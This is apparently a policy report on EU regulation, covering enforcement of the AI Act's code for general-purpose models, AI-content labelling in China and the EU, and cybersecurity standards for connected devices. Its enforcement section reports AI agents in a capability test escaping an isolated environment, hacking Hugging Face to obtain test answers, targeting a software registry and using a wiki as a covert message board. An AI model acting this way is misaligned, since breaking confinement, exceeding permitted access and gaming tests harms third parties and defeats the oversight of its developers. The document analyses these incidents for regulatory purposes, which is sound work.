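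A company that ignores such a request can receive a second one, and only then risks a fine for not answering. The requests were still demanding. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expected providers to have checked whether the rules cover their models, prepared their documentation and either signed the code or complied with its three chapters in another way. Mätzler's firm, which represents model providers in the EU, found supervision "very cooperative" before August. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers.

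### The break-in at Hugging Face

The first serious test of the rules began before the AI Office could enforce them. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions on its own, such as running programs or visiting websites. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own agents had carried out the break-in.

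*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI measured how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had switched off some of their safeguards and confined the models to an isolated environment without internet access. Without being told to, the models used a previously unknown software flaw to get online and then hacked Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test.

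OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code sets a deadline in days for signatories. According to Arnold and Llerena, the laws of California, New York and Illinois arguably did not require a report. Three of the four kinds of incident those laws cover involve actual harm, such as death or injury, and the fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Bastians and Herbosch, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), consider the break-in reportable under the EU's Act but warn that future incidents may not be.

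OpenAI's handling of other incidents supports that warning. On 11 September, independent security researchers revealed that in May its agents had targeted RubyGems, a registry from which programmers download software. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed an incident report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The article adds that the Act does not make entirely clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

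Accounts differ on a third case, in which OpenAI's agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Cornelißen writes that the Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report about the incident, but Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported it. Either way, the AI Office seems to depend heavily on companies' own judgment of what is serious. It learned of the RubyGems incident because outsiders had investigated.

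The Commission's tone hardened in September. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said providers should "get their house in order" and pointed out that it can restrict or recall models. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said the AI Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and model monitoring. She did not name the companies. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), they included OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both had already voluntarily supplied documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient.

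Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that Virkkunen said in a speech five days earlier that the questions about security include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. What went wrong in July was close to a breakout of this kind.

It is disputed whether the Act covers such incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it escaped during a test. A Commission official replied that the AI Office "won't enforce in the testing phase", but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face customers in the EU were affected, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which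 summarises the report.

The official's position is sensible as policy, since a company should not escape scrutiny just because its model did damage before release. But a court may not agree that the exemption's wording allows this, and under it the AI Office can act only after a model has got out. The code goes further, because its signatories commit to managing systemic risk over a model's whole life, including development. If Scannell is right, the AI Office may be unable to enforce the part of that commitment that would have mattered most in July.

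By early December the AI Office had not announced any fines or any orders to change, restrict or withdraw a model. Four months is a short time for an investigation of this kind, so the lack of announcements is weak evidence of how strict the office will be.

### A faster text and a bar set by companies

If the Commission had requested a standard when the Act entered into force in August 2024, and it had taken the average of 6.1 years, the standard would have been cited in autumn 2030. The technology moves much faster. When the code came out, its chairs gave OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as examples of the most advanced models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. A year later, newer models were breaking out of test environments. The code is close to current practice because the leading developers already had safety policies with similar steps. CSET, a research centre at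 Georgetown University, thinks the code may serve as a minimum standard that shapes what is expected of AI developers around the world.

The main objection to the code is that it may change little about how companies behave, because it builds on what they already do and lets them decide how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code a year before their agents broke into other organisations' systems. According to Bot Mutiny, the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, warned in October that leading developers are building ever more powerful models with inadequate cybersecurity and safety practices. This suggests that following a procedure is not enough when the company also judges the result, though it doesn't prove that the code failed, since nobody knows what the companies would have done without it.

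But a harmonised standard might not have been stricter. People from AI companies also sit on JTC 21, and its draft on bias also lets the provider choose the measure and set the tolerable error. When experts don't agree on a limit, a committee tends to leave it to the company, as the code's chairs did, but takes several years longer to do so. The objection supports having outside evaluators and an active regulator more than it supports waiting for a standard.

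The code's weaker legal effect is an advantage here, because the AI Office can reject a company's risk limits without first rebutting a presumption that they are lawful. How much this helps depends on whether the office has the staff and confidence to challenge the companies' own experts, which it has not yet done in public.

The Act describes the code as a stopgap, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards to replace it, according to European Parliament Research. The Commission describes the code and standards as similar practical tools. If it requested a standard for general-purpose models in January 2027, the standard would be ready for use in early 2033 at the average pace, or in 2031 if the Commission meets its new four-year target. The standard would give developers legal certainty. But if it still let them set their own limits, the AI Office would have to prove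 that a company did not conform, even if the company had only kept to a limit it chose itself.

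## Labelling of AI-generated content in China and the EU

China and the EU both require companies to mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video. The Chinese state set out the technical detail in a mandatory standard, which took effect on the same day as the labelling rules it supports. The EU relies on a voluntary code of practice, which is separate from the code for general-purpose models. China thus wrote the technical rules for labelling itself, which the European Commission has so far declined to do for high-risk AI.

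The Chinese and EU duties partly overlap. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect it as artificial. Article 50(4) requires deployers, the companies and other bodies that use AI systems, to label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. China's rules also bind app stores, social media platforms and the people who upload content.

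### China's mandatory standard

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the country's labelling rules with three other authorities as the *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It released them on 14 March 2025 together with the standard, GB 45438-2025, and both applied from 1 September, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025).

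Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) reports that TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, finalised the standard's text with the market regulator. According to the foreword to the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission proposed the standard and administers it. That office is the internet regulator under its Communist Party name, so one institution controlled both the rules and the technical detail.

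Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* explains that a Chinese standard whose number begins with "GB" is mandatory and has almost the same authority as a law. A company in China can't choose another method of complying, although it could under most European harmonised standards.

The standard defines the visible labels precisely enough for anyone to check them:

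| Content | Visible label |
| --- | --- |
| Text | Words such as "AI-generated", or a small "AI" mark, at the start, at the end or in between |
| Images | Words along an edge or in a corner, at least 5 per cent as high as the image's shortest side |
| Audio | A spoken notice, or the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI" |
| Video | Words of the same minimum height in the opening shot, for at least two seconds |

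The hidden label is a line of text in the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with its content. Suppose someone makes a picture with a chatbot and posts it on a social network. The chatbot's provider writes a "1" into the file to mark the picture as AI-generated, and adds its own name and a unique number for the picture. The social network reads this label, shows its users a notice and adds its own name and number. If the metadata is missing but the person declares that AI made the picture, the value is "2", for possible AI content. If the network itself finds signs of AI, the value is "3", for suspected AI content.

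The standard permits digital watermarks, which hide the signal in the picture or sound itself, but does not require them. Yu Yonghe, who heads the regulator's technology bureau, explained in a February 2026 article that watermarks are more robust, but many small and medium-sized platforms lack the skills to use them (translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, 2026). Only the details of the last platform that distributed the file are kept in it, also to save costs.

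### The EU's code of practice

The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI on ten subjects, none of which covers Article 50. The Act instead provides for codes of practice on labelling. The Commission selected chairs for the drafting in October 2025 and published the finished code on 10 June 2026. According to CEPIS's *European Commission Publishes Final AI Content Labelling Code of Practice* (2026), six independent experts developed the code with contributions from AI providers, developers of marking techniques, civil society organisations and academics.

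The code has one section for providers, on marking and detection, and another for deployers, on labelling deepfakes and text. The providers' working group had to work from general criteria in Article 50(2). Marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The EU has also created icons that deployers may use as labels.

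The code is voluntary and, like the code for general-purpose models, gives no presumption of conformity. But the European Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, have found it adequate, so signatories can rely on its measures to show that they comply. The European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) explains that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they keep to the code. A company that uses another method must show that the method is adequate, and authorities in different countries may examine it separately. If the Commission had found the code inadequate, it could have written common rules itself.

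That arrangement seems to have attracted companies. By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed, according to a list from the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 signed the providers' section and 219 signed the deployers' section. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Meta, although Meta refused to sign the code for general-purpose models. The list does not include xAI or the Chinese company ByteDance, which owns TikTok.

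### How long companies had

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus gave some providers until 2 December. The new Article 111(4) covers providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text, including general-purpose systems, if the system was on the market before 2 August. It postpones only the duty to mark output under Article 50(2), so deployers got no extra time.

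| Case | Duty applies from |
| --- | --- |
| Provider of an image generator first sold in May 2026 must mark its output | 2 December 2026 |
| Provider of an image generator first sold in September 2026 must mark its output | First sale |
| Advertising agency must label a deepfake made with either generator | 2 August 2026 |

The European Parliament and Council said the four months would give providers time to adapt "without disrupting the market". Every older generator had to comply within those four months, so the concession is far narrower than the exemption for older high-risk systems, which is often open-ended. But Article 111(4) has no rule on updates, so a provider that released a new version of its generator in September couldn't be sure it still had the extra time.

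The next table counts the days between the publication of each technical text and the date on which companies had to comply.

| Companies | Text published | Duty applied | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China, all services | 14 March 2025 | 1 September 2025 | 171 |
| EU, generators already on sale | 10 June 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 175 |
| EU, generators first sold on 2 August | 10 June 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 53 |

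The extension gave established providers in the EU about as much time to comply as companies in China had. But providers could not count on it until the legislators agreed, and it took effect only days before the original deadline. Companies in China had been able to read a draft of the measures since September 2024, and their deadline was firm from March 2025.

Chinese companies did not have all the detail in March, though. On 28 August, four days before the duty applied, TC260 adopted its guide to writing the hidden label into common image formats such as JPEG and PNG, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content*. MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content* (2025) reports that this was one of six guides the committee issued that week. The others covered text, audio and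 video files, metadata protection and detection. The standard already set out the content of the hidden label, so engineers could do much of the work without the guides, but some probably had to make late corrections. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and WeChat introduced their labelling features on 1 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *China's top social media platforms take steps to comply* (2025).

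### Labels in practice

It is too early to measure how well the EU's rules work, because generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The number of signatories does not show whether their marks survive when someone edits or uploads a file.

China has more experience with labelling than the EU. Yu reported that in the first four months the large AI services, including Doubao and DeepSeek, labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content and supplied more than a billion files containing labels. Social networks added notices to more than 220 million pieces. In a survey a month after the start, 76.4 per cent of respondents had clearly noticed more labels, and 60 per cent found them effective for identifying AI content.

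These figures show that companies built the system, but they do not give a compliance rate, because Yu did not estimate how much content went unlabelled. Files make up less than 1 per cent of the 150 billion, so most of the labels were probably on answers inside chatbots, where users already know they are dealing with AI. The survey came from the secretariat of TC260, the committee that had worked on the standard, and Yu gave no sample size.

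OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), a review of the first ten months, gives a less favourable picture. In early June 2026, its author found many clearly AI-generated videos without labels on WeChat and the social network Xiaohongshu. A researcher from the newsletter ChinaTalk had found the same on Xiaohongshu in February. Neither check has a stated sample size, so they show that labels are often missing but not what share of videos lack them. The authorities also acted against ByteDance in April, according to Invezz's *China flags ByteDance platforms over AI content labelling violations* (2026).

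One cause is that the hidden label is stored in metadata. A screenshot, a change of format or an export from editing software can remove it even when nobody intends to deceive. People who do want to deceive can also remove the visible label with free tools or a paid service.

If the metadata is gone and the user declares nothing, the platform has to detect AI content itself. OCPL cites research in which commercial detectors scored 91 per cent on images made entirely by AI, but 55 per cent on real images that AI had partly altered. Detectors can also lose up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on images from newer models. They also mistake human work for AI content, and some artists on Chinese platforms now livestream their drawing to prove they didn't use AI.

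The regulator's campaigns remove some of the problematic content that platforms miss. One campaign removed 960,000 pieces in two months. OCPL considers this very little, since people upload more than 130 million videos a day to the Chinese internet. But most of those videos may not be AI-generated, which weakens the comparison.

The rules themselves create another gap. A provider may supply content without the visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it, provided that the hidden label stays in the file and the provider keeps a record for at least six months. The exception has legitimate uses, such as letting an artist keep words off a picture. But ByteDance's image and video service Dreamina has made it a paid feature, adding visible labels only for free users. A paying user can therefore get a picture with neither label by taking a screenshot.

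Researchers could run a proper test without much difficulty by making a few hundred files with each large generator, uploading them to each platform, and counting how many still carry a label and how many trigger a notice. The same test would work in the EU, although Article 50 does not require platforms to preserve the marks.

### When the state writes the standard

China's mandatory standard was on time for the 2025 measures, but it applied five years and eight months after the original duty to label. Companies in China have had to give deceptive synthetic audio and video a "prominent" label since January 2020, and no technical standard defined the word. In January 2023 the state extended the duty to text and images and introduced hidden labels. TC260 published a first guide that August, according to Inside Privacy's *Labeling of AI-Generated Content* (2023). Until the mandatory standard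 applied, China enforced a vague law, which gave the regulator and the platforms experience to draw on for the standard.

China did not draft its standard much faster than the EU drafted its code. About six months passed between the Chinese draft and the final text, though officials must have worked on it before that, and the EU's experts needed about eight months. The EU's code was late mainly because the Commission did not select the chairs until 14 months after the Act entered into force. If it had selected them at once, the same pace would have produced a code in spring 2025, more than a year before the duty applied. The AI Office was then running the drafting of the other code, though, and perhaps could not have managed both. State authorship did give China one clear advantage, because the regulator could set the dates of the duty and the standard together, whereas the Commission could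 not move a date without Parliament and the Council.

The EU was more open than China about who took part in drafting. The foreword to the Chinese standard names no companies or individual drafters. Yu wrote that legal, technical and standards experts contributed and that leading platforms tested the system, but an outsider can't tell which of them asked for metadata instead of watermarks. The Commission published the names of the participants in the EU code's working groups, which is more than it has obtained from JTC 21, but the names don't show whose comments changed the text.

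The Chinese standard's rules on visible labels are very well drafted, because a small company can follow them without a lawyer and an inspector can check them in seconds. The standard is weakest where the engineering is hard, and the state finished it quickly partly by leaving difficult questions open. The regulator made watermarks optional to suit the platforms with the least expertise, and it set no binding requirement for how reliably platforms must detect AI content. The rules also require a visible label only where content may confuse the public, but they don't clearly define what counts as confusing.

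Labelling is also a much narrower task than most of those facing JTC 21. Officials can require letters to be at least 5 per cent of a picture's height without resolving any dispute about values. They cannot use a similar measurement to decide whether the remaining risk to a job applicant is acceptable. The draft standard on risk management must cover every kind of high-risk system and, as Nannini and colleagues note, requires providers to consider a system's autonomy and how its behaviour adapts during use. China's experience therefore gives the Commission some reason to write common specifications for a subject such as record keeping, which is largely a matter of deciding which events a system must log and in what format. It gives much less reason to expect that officials could do the same for risk management or bias.

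## Cybersecurity of wireless and connected devices

Three years before the Digital Omnibus on AI, late standards also led the European Commission to postpone cybersecurity duties for wireless devices, such as baby monitors, smartwatches and connected toys. CEN and CENELEC have since delivered the standards, and the duties have applied since August 2025, so that postponement can now be judged by its results. The Cyber Resilience Act, a broader law, will replace these duties in December 2027, and its standards are late too.

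### The duties and their postponement

The Radio Equipment Directive of 2014 is the EU law on products that use radio signals, including anything with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Three of its essential requirements concern cybersecurity, but they apply only to the kinds of device that the European Commission selects. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30* (2022) made that selection and set an application date of 1 August 2024.

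- Point (d) protects networks. It covers every radio device that can communicate over the internet, directly or through another device.
- Point (e) protects personal data and privacy. It covers internet-connected devices, and also toys, wearables and childcare devices that never go online, if they can process personal, traffic or location data. The text on EU Monitor gives child monitors as an example.
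- Point (f) protects against fraud. It covers internet-connected devices that handle money or virtual currency.

Attackers had already exploited weaknesses of this kind. In 2016 a program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and video recorders by trying a short list of factory passwords. Attackers then used such devices to make Twitter, Netflix and other sites unreachable for hours. In 2017 the German network regulator banned a doll called My Friend Cayla, because anyone nearby could connect to it over Bluetooth and listen to the child.

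As with biometric systems under the AI Act, a manufacturer may assess its own device against these requirements only if it has fully applied harmonised standards that the Commission has cited. Otherwise it needs a notified body. In 2022 there were no such standards.

The Commission requested the standards from CEN and CENELEC in August 2022, nine months after it had adopted the duties, and set a deadline of 30 September 2023. That left less than 14 months for work that takes three years on average. The two organisations asked for at least nine more months, which would have moved the deadline to the end of June 2024. The Commission would then have had one month to assess and cite the standards before the duties applied.

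Manufacturers were already worried in April 2023, when Euralarm, an association of fire and security companies, called the drafting "extremely fast" but warned that the August 2024 applicability date would keep many existing and new products off the market (Euro Security, *Euralarm calls for postponement of the applicability date of the RED DA*, 2023).

In July 2023, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2444* moved the application date to 1 August 2025. According to its recitals, manufacturers don't have to use harmonised standards, but compliance without them is "very cumbersome". Because the European Commission had set the original date itself, it could change it without a vote in Parliament or the Council, though either could have objected. It published the change nine months before the original date. The Digital Omnibus, which needed the approval of both institutions, came only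 days before the first AI duties it postponed were due to apply.

The memorandum to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 20.7.2023 amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30* (2023) summarises 45 responses to a public consultation, 36 of them from industry and two from consumer associations. Some respondents considered wireless devices so insecure that manufacturers should have to act urgently, while others wanted an even longer delay. Some laboratories said they were ready to test devices. The Commission correctly replied that the delay did not stop any manufacturer from complying early. But the duties mattered most for manufacturers that did not already take security seriously, and they were less likely to comply early.

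CEN and CENELEC finished the standard, EN 18031, in 2024, with one part for each of the three requirements. The Commission cited the parts on 30 January 2025, two and a half years after requesting them. In 2024, harmonised standards developed in Europe took more than four years on average to go from request to citation, so the drafters had little chance of meeting their deadline, and they missed it despite working quickly.

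The citation came six months after the original application date and six months before the new one. If the Commission had kept the original date, every manufacturer of these devices would have needed a notified body for the first six months. The postponement therefore did what the Commission wanted. It gave manufacturers six months to prepare with a cited standard, which is more than providers of high-risk AI may get on most subjects.

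### The restrictions on EN 18031

*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025) cites all three parts of the standard with restrictions. Where a restriction applies, a manufacturer can follow the standard fully and still have no presumption of conformity.

One restriction, on passwords, applies to all three parts. Two clauses on default passwords allow manufacturers to make passwords optional. The Commission considered that this could let a stranger gain access to the device, so a manufacturer loses the presumption of conformity if users can choose not to set and use a password, but keeps it if a password is compulsory.

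Another restriction, under the part on personal data, applies to toys and childcare devices. The standard accepts several methods of deciding who may use a device or see its data. A device might give people rights according to their role, let the owner of data decide who else may see it, or enforce rules that users cannot change. The Commission found that some of these methods might not be compatible with control by a parent or guardian, so the presumption holds only if the device ensures such control.

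Devices that handle money face a stricter restriction. Manufacturers must protect software updates, because a criminal who can install a false update on a payment device may be able to redirect the payments. The standard lists four kinds of protection: digital signatures (which prove who issued the update), secure connections, access controls, and other methods. The Commission decided that none of them is sufficient on its own for financial assets, so it withheld the presumption of conformity from the criteria for secure updates. A manufacturer of payment devices cannot regain the presumption through better design, even by combining several protections, and therefore needs a notified body to assess the device against the requirement on fraud.

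The Commission also excluded the sections headed "rationale" and "guidance", which explain the standard and give examples. Some of the guidance refers to documents of national standards bodies, which harmonised standards should not normally do. The excluded sections contain no specifications, so their exclusion makes little difference to manufacturers.

The Commission's decision to cite the standard with restrictions was a sensible compromise. Sending it back for correction would probably have taken months, the duties were due to apply in August, and most manufacturers could design their products to avoid the problems. However, the restrictions appear in the Official Journal and not in the standard, so an engineer who reads only EN 18031 could build a device with an optional password and wrongly conclude that the company can assess its compliance itself.

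### A baby monitor with an optional password

Suppose a company makes a baby monitor whose camera sends video over the internet to the parents' phones. The monitor doesn't handle payments, so only the requirements on networks and personal data apply. The table shows who must assess several versions of the monitor if the company follows the relevant parts of EN 18031 in every other respect.

| Design | Network protection (d) | Personal data (e) |
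| --- | --- | --- |
| Compulsory password, parents control access | Company | Company |
| User can skip the password | Notified body | Notified body |
| Compulsory password, but parental control not ensured | Company | Notified body |
| No internet connection, compulsory password, parents control access | Does not apply | Company |

For the version with the optional password, the notified body would usually examine the technical design and supporting evidence, and issue a certificate if satisfied. The company might argue that a stranger can't connect anyway, because the camera accepts a new phone only after someone presses a button on it. The notified body could accept or reject this argument. The Commission has already found that the optional password leaves a risk, so the company would need to show convincingly that something else removes it.

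Most companies in this position would presumably remove the option to skip the password, which costs far less than an outside examination. The restriction can therefore make products safer without anyone examining them. It works because the Commission identified one specific fault that a manufacturer can easily correct. A similar restriction for bias in a hiring tool would be much harder to write.

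### The cost of the year's delay

From August 2024 to July 2025, manufacturers could still supply the EU market with internet-connected cameras, toys and watches that did not meet the 2022 cybersecurity requirements. Shops could sell their remaining stock after that, and many of these devices will stay in use for years. The 2022 requirements do not oblige anyone to replace them or fix their faults.

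The one-year delay exempted only about one year's supply of wireless devices, because EU product law normally applies to each unit rather than to the model. A baby monitor that reached the market in September 2025 had to comply even if the company had designed it in 2020. By contrast, the AI Act's exemption for existing systems also covers later sales of the same design, so a 16-month delay may exempt some AI systems permanently.

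The number of attacks the duties would have prevented is much harder to estimate. The Commission's memorandum does not estimate how many devices are insecure or how much harm they might cause. Networks of hijacked devices also mix products from many countries and years, so attacks can rarely be traced to devices sold during the delay. Some of those devices have probably been misused, given how easily Mirai spread, but there is no reliable figure.

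The Commission could perhaps have avoided part of the delay. In April 2024 the United Kingdom began enforcing a law that bans shared default passwords on connected consumer products. Each device must have its own password or let the user set one, a rule simple enough not to need a new standard. The EU's three requirements are broader and don't mention passwords, so the Commission would have needed a separate act to impose the same rule. Instead, it postponed all three requirements together, including protections that many manufacturers already knew how to provide.

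The case for the delay depends partly on whether notified bodies could have handled the demand for assessments. According to the newsletter adamleonsmith, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive assessment by a notified body before EN 18031 was cited. The laboratories that said they were ready in 2023 stood to gain business, and Euralarm's members stood to benefit from more time. Neither the Commission nor the laboratories said how many devices the laboratories could examine in a year, so it is unclear whether keeping the original date would have caused a shortage.

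There is also little public evidence of what manufacturers did after August 2025, and no official count of how many followed EN 18031, went to a notified body or withdrew a product. However, according to IBF Solutions' *Current status of standardisation for the Cyber Resilience Act*, many of the requirements in the general standards for the new law build on EN 18031.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/339* (2026) repeals the duties in their present form from 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full. Authorities can still act afterwards against devices that reached the market between August 2025 and that date, according to Europalov's *(Utkast) Delegert kommisjonsforordning (EU) …/… av 16. februar 2026* (2026). Because of the postponement, the duties will have governed new devices for 28 months instead of 40, almost a third less.

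### The standards for the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act has been in force since December 2024. It covers most hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network, from baby monitors to browsers and operating systems. Manufacturers must design these products securely and, for years after the sale, deal with vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit.

This time the Commission asked for standards sooner, on 3 February 2025, just over three months after Parliament and the Council signed the law. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, accepted the request on 3 April and promised to deliver the standards at least a year before the law applied, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

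The request covers 41 standards. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending Commission Implementing Decision C(2025)618* (July 2026) proposed extending the deadlines for 28 of them by two months.

| Standards | Number | Original deadline | Proposed in July 2026 | Time from original deadline to full duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secure design in general, and handling of vulnerabilities | 2 | 30 August 2026 | 30 October 2026 | 15 months |
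| Requirements for particular products | 26 | 30 October 2026 | 31 December 2026 | 13 months |
| General technical measures, such as secure settings and updates | 13 | 30 October 2027 | Unchanged | 6 weeks |

The request ruled out the promised full year from the start, because 13 of the standards were due only six weeks before the law applied. The deadlines for the other 28 were also ambitious. The Commission allowed 19 to 21 months for them, although the three parts of EN 18031 had taken about two years.

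Accounts of the current deadlines differ. IBF Solutions, a company that sells product safety software, reports that on 10 November 2026 the Commission extended them by three months in total. The standard on vulnerabilities would then be due at the end of November, and those for particular products at the end of January 2027. *Where the CRA stands today* (2026), from cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law, states that the Commission never formally adopted the July draft. Both may be right if the Commission replaced the draft with a longer extension. IBF Solutions gives the number and date of the decision, so its account seems more reliable.

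On 18 November the standards bodies published their first documents supporting the Cyber Resilience Act, a vocabulary (EN 40000-1-1) and a standard on general principles (EN 40000-1-2). The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* described the publication as "both a signal and a tool". But publication does not give manufacturers a presumption of conformity, and IBF Solutions knows of no plan to cite the standard on principles. By November the Commission had not cited any standard under the Act.

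Among the general standards, EN 40000-1-3, on handling vulnerabilities, is the most likely to be cited. Its public enquiry closed on 5 March 2026, according to CEN's *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2025), but the standard was still a draft in November. Applus+ Laboratories noted that EN 40000-1-4, on general technical measures, had not completed a public enquiry.

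Work on standards for particular products is further along. In August, ETSI opened the approval procedure for 17 draft standards (Poireault, 2026, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*). The drafts cover products including password managers, routers and connected toys, and anyone can read them. The last comment periods ended in mid-November, so if the deadline is now the end of January, the drafters have about eleven weeks to deal with the final comments.

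The Commission seems to have learned from EN 18031. The minutes of the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026), held in June, record that its staff were assessing some drafts for the second or third time. Drafters working on different products had also agreed on a common approach to secure updates, one of the subjects of the Commission's restrictions on EN 18031. If these checks work, the Commission will be able to cite more of the standards without restrictions. The checks also take time, though it is unclear how much of the present delay they explain.

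### Self-assessment when the standards are missing

A late standard affects some manufacturers under the Cyber Resilience Act far more than others, because the conformity assessment rules in Article 32 depend on how important the product is for security.

| Product | Category | With cited standards | Without them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photo-editing program | Ordinary | Self-assessment | Self-assessment |
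| Baby monitor | Important, class I | Self-assessment | Notified body |
| Firewall | Important, class II | Notified body or certification | Notified body or certification |

Manufacturers of class I products can also assess their own products if they apply common specifications or a suitable European cybersecurity certification scheme. The Commission plans a legal act that would give products certified under one such scheme, EUCC, a presumption of conformity. EUCC mainly suits chips and smartcards, so it is unlikely to help a manufacturer of baby monitors.

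Today the company with the baby monitor can make the password compulsory, follow EN 18031 and sell the monitor without an outside assessment. If there is no cited standard for such products on 11 December 2027, the same monitor will need assessment by a notified body from that day, even though it is no less secure. For this reason, cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026) advises manufacturers to track the date of citation rather than the drafting deadline.

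Whether the standard arrives in time depends mostly on how quickly the Commission cites it. If the Commission receives the text at the end of January 2027 and takes its recent average of 0.7 years, the company will have about eight weeks to use the standard before the duties apply. If the Commission takes only three months, as it did for the AI standard on quality management, the company will have more than seven months. The company would also need a cited standard on handling vulnerabilities before it could assess the whole product itself. The 13 general standards due in October 2027 will almost certainly be too late for December, but they matter less here because they mainly serve ordinary products, which manufacturers can assess on their own anyway.

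Manufacturers that have no standard to follow will compete for notified bodies to assess their products. The timetable in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* gives member states until 11 December 2026 to have enough of these bodies. Participants at the June meeting expected competition to increase, partly because some manufacturers of ordinary products may also want an outside assessment. About 300 representatives of assessment bodies attended an event in April, which suggests interest but doesn't show how many products they could assess.

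The missing standards also make it harder to authorise these bodies, because authorities normally check a body's competence against the standards it will apply. The Commission has suggested other ways to check competence in the meantime. In June it was about to circulate an analysis of how bodies approved for radio equipment differ from those approved under EUCC for the purposes of the new law. Experience with radio equipment probably helps, but participants at the June meeting pointed out that the two laws have different testing requirements for notified bodies.

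Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI product that meets that law's essential requirements for secure design can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. Its provider may then depend less on JTC 21's unfinished cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, but must still meet the AI Act's requirements on accuracy and robustness.

### Incident reporting without standards

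The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026, a date that did not depend on technical standards being ready. Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026).

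The reporting duty also covers products sold before December 2027. If criminals start using a flaw in a baby monitor from 2024, its manufacturer must report the flaw, even though the monitor never had to meet the law's design requirements. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened the reporting platform on the day the duty began.

The Digital Omnibus effectively postponed incident reporting for high-risk AI along with the technical requirements. Yet a provider does not need a standard for measuring bias to report that its hiring tool has discriminated against applicants, at least when the discrimination is obvious. The Cyber Resilience Act suggests that the EU could have kept such reporting on schedule while giving providers more time to meet the technical requirements.

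## Medical devices

In April 2017 Parliament and the Council adopted two regulations to replace the EU's medical device laws from the 1990s. The Medical Devices Regulation covers products from syringes to pacemakers, and the In Vitro Diagnostics Regulation covers tests on samples such as blood. Almost ten years later, hospitals can still buy devices that have passed only the older checks. Harmonised standards were late here too, but were probably not the main reason for the delay.

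### The PIP scandal and the stricter rules

In March 2010 French inspectors discovered that the company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had been filling breast implants with cheap silicone made for industrial use. Surgeons had put PIP implants into several hundred thousand women worldwide. A British review led by Bruce Keogh, the health service's medical director, concluded in 2012 that the implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence that the silicone was toxic.

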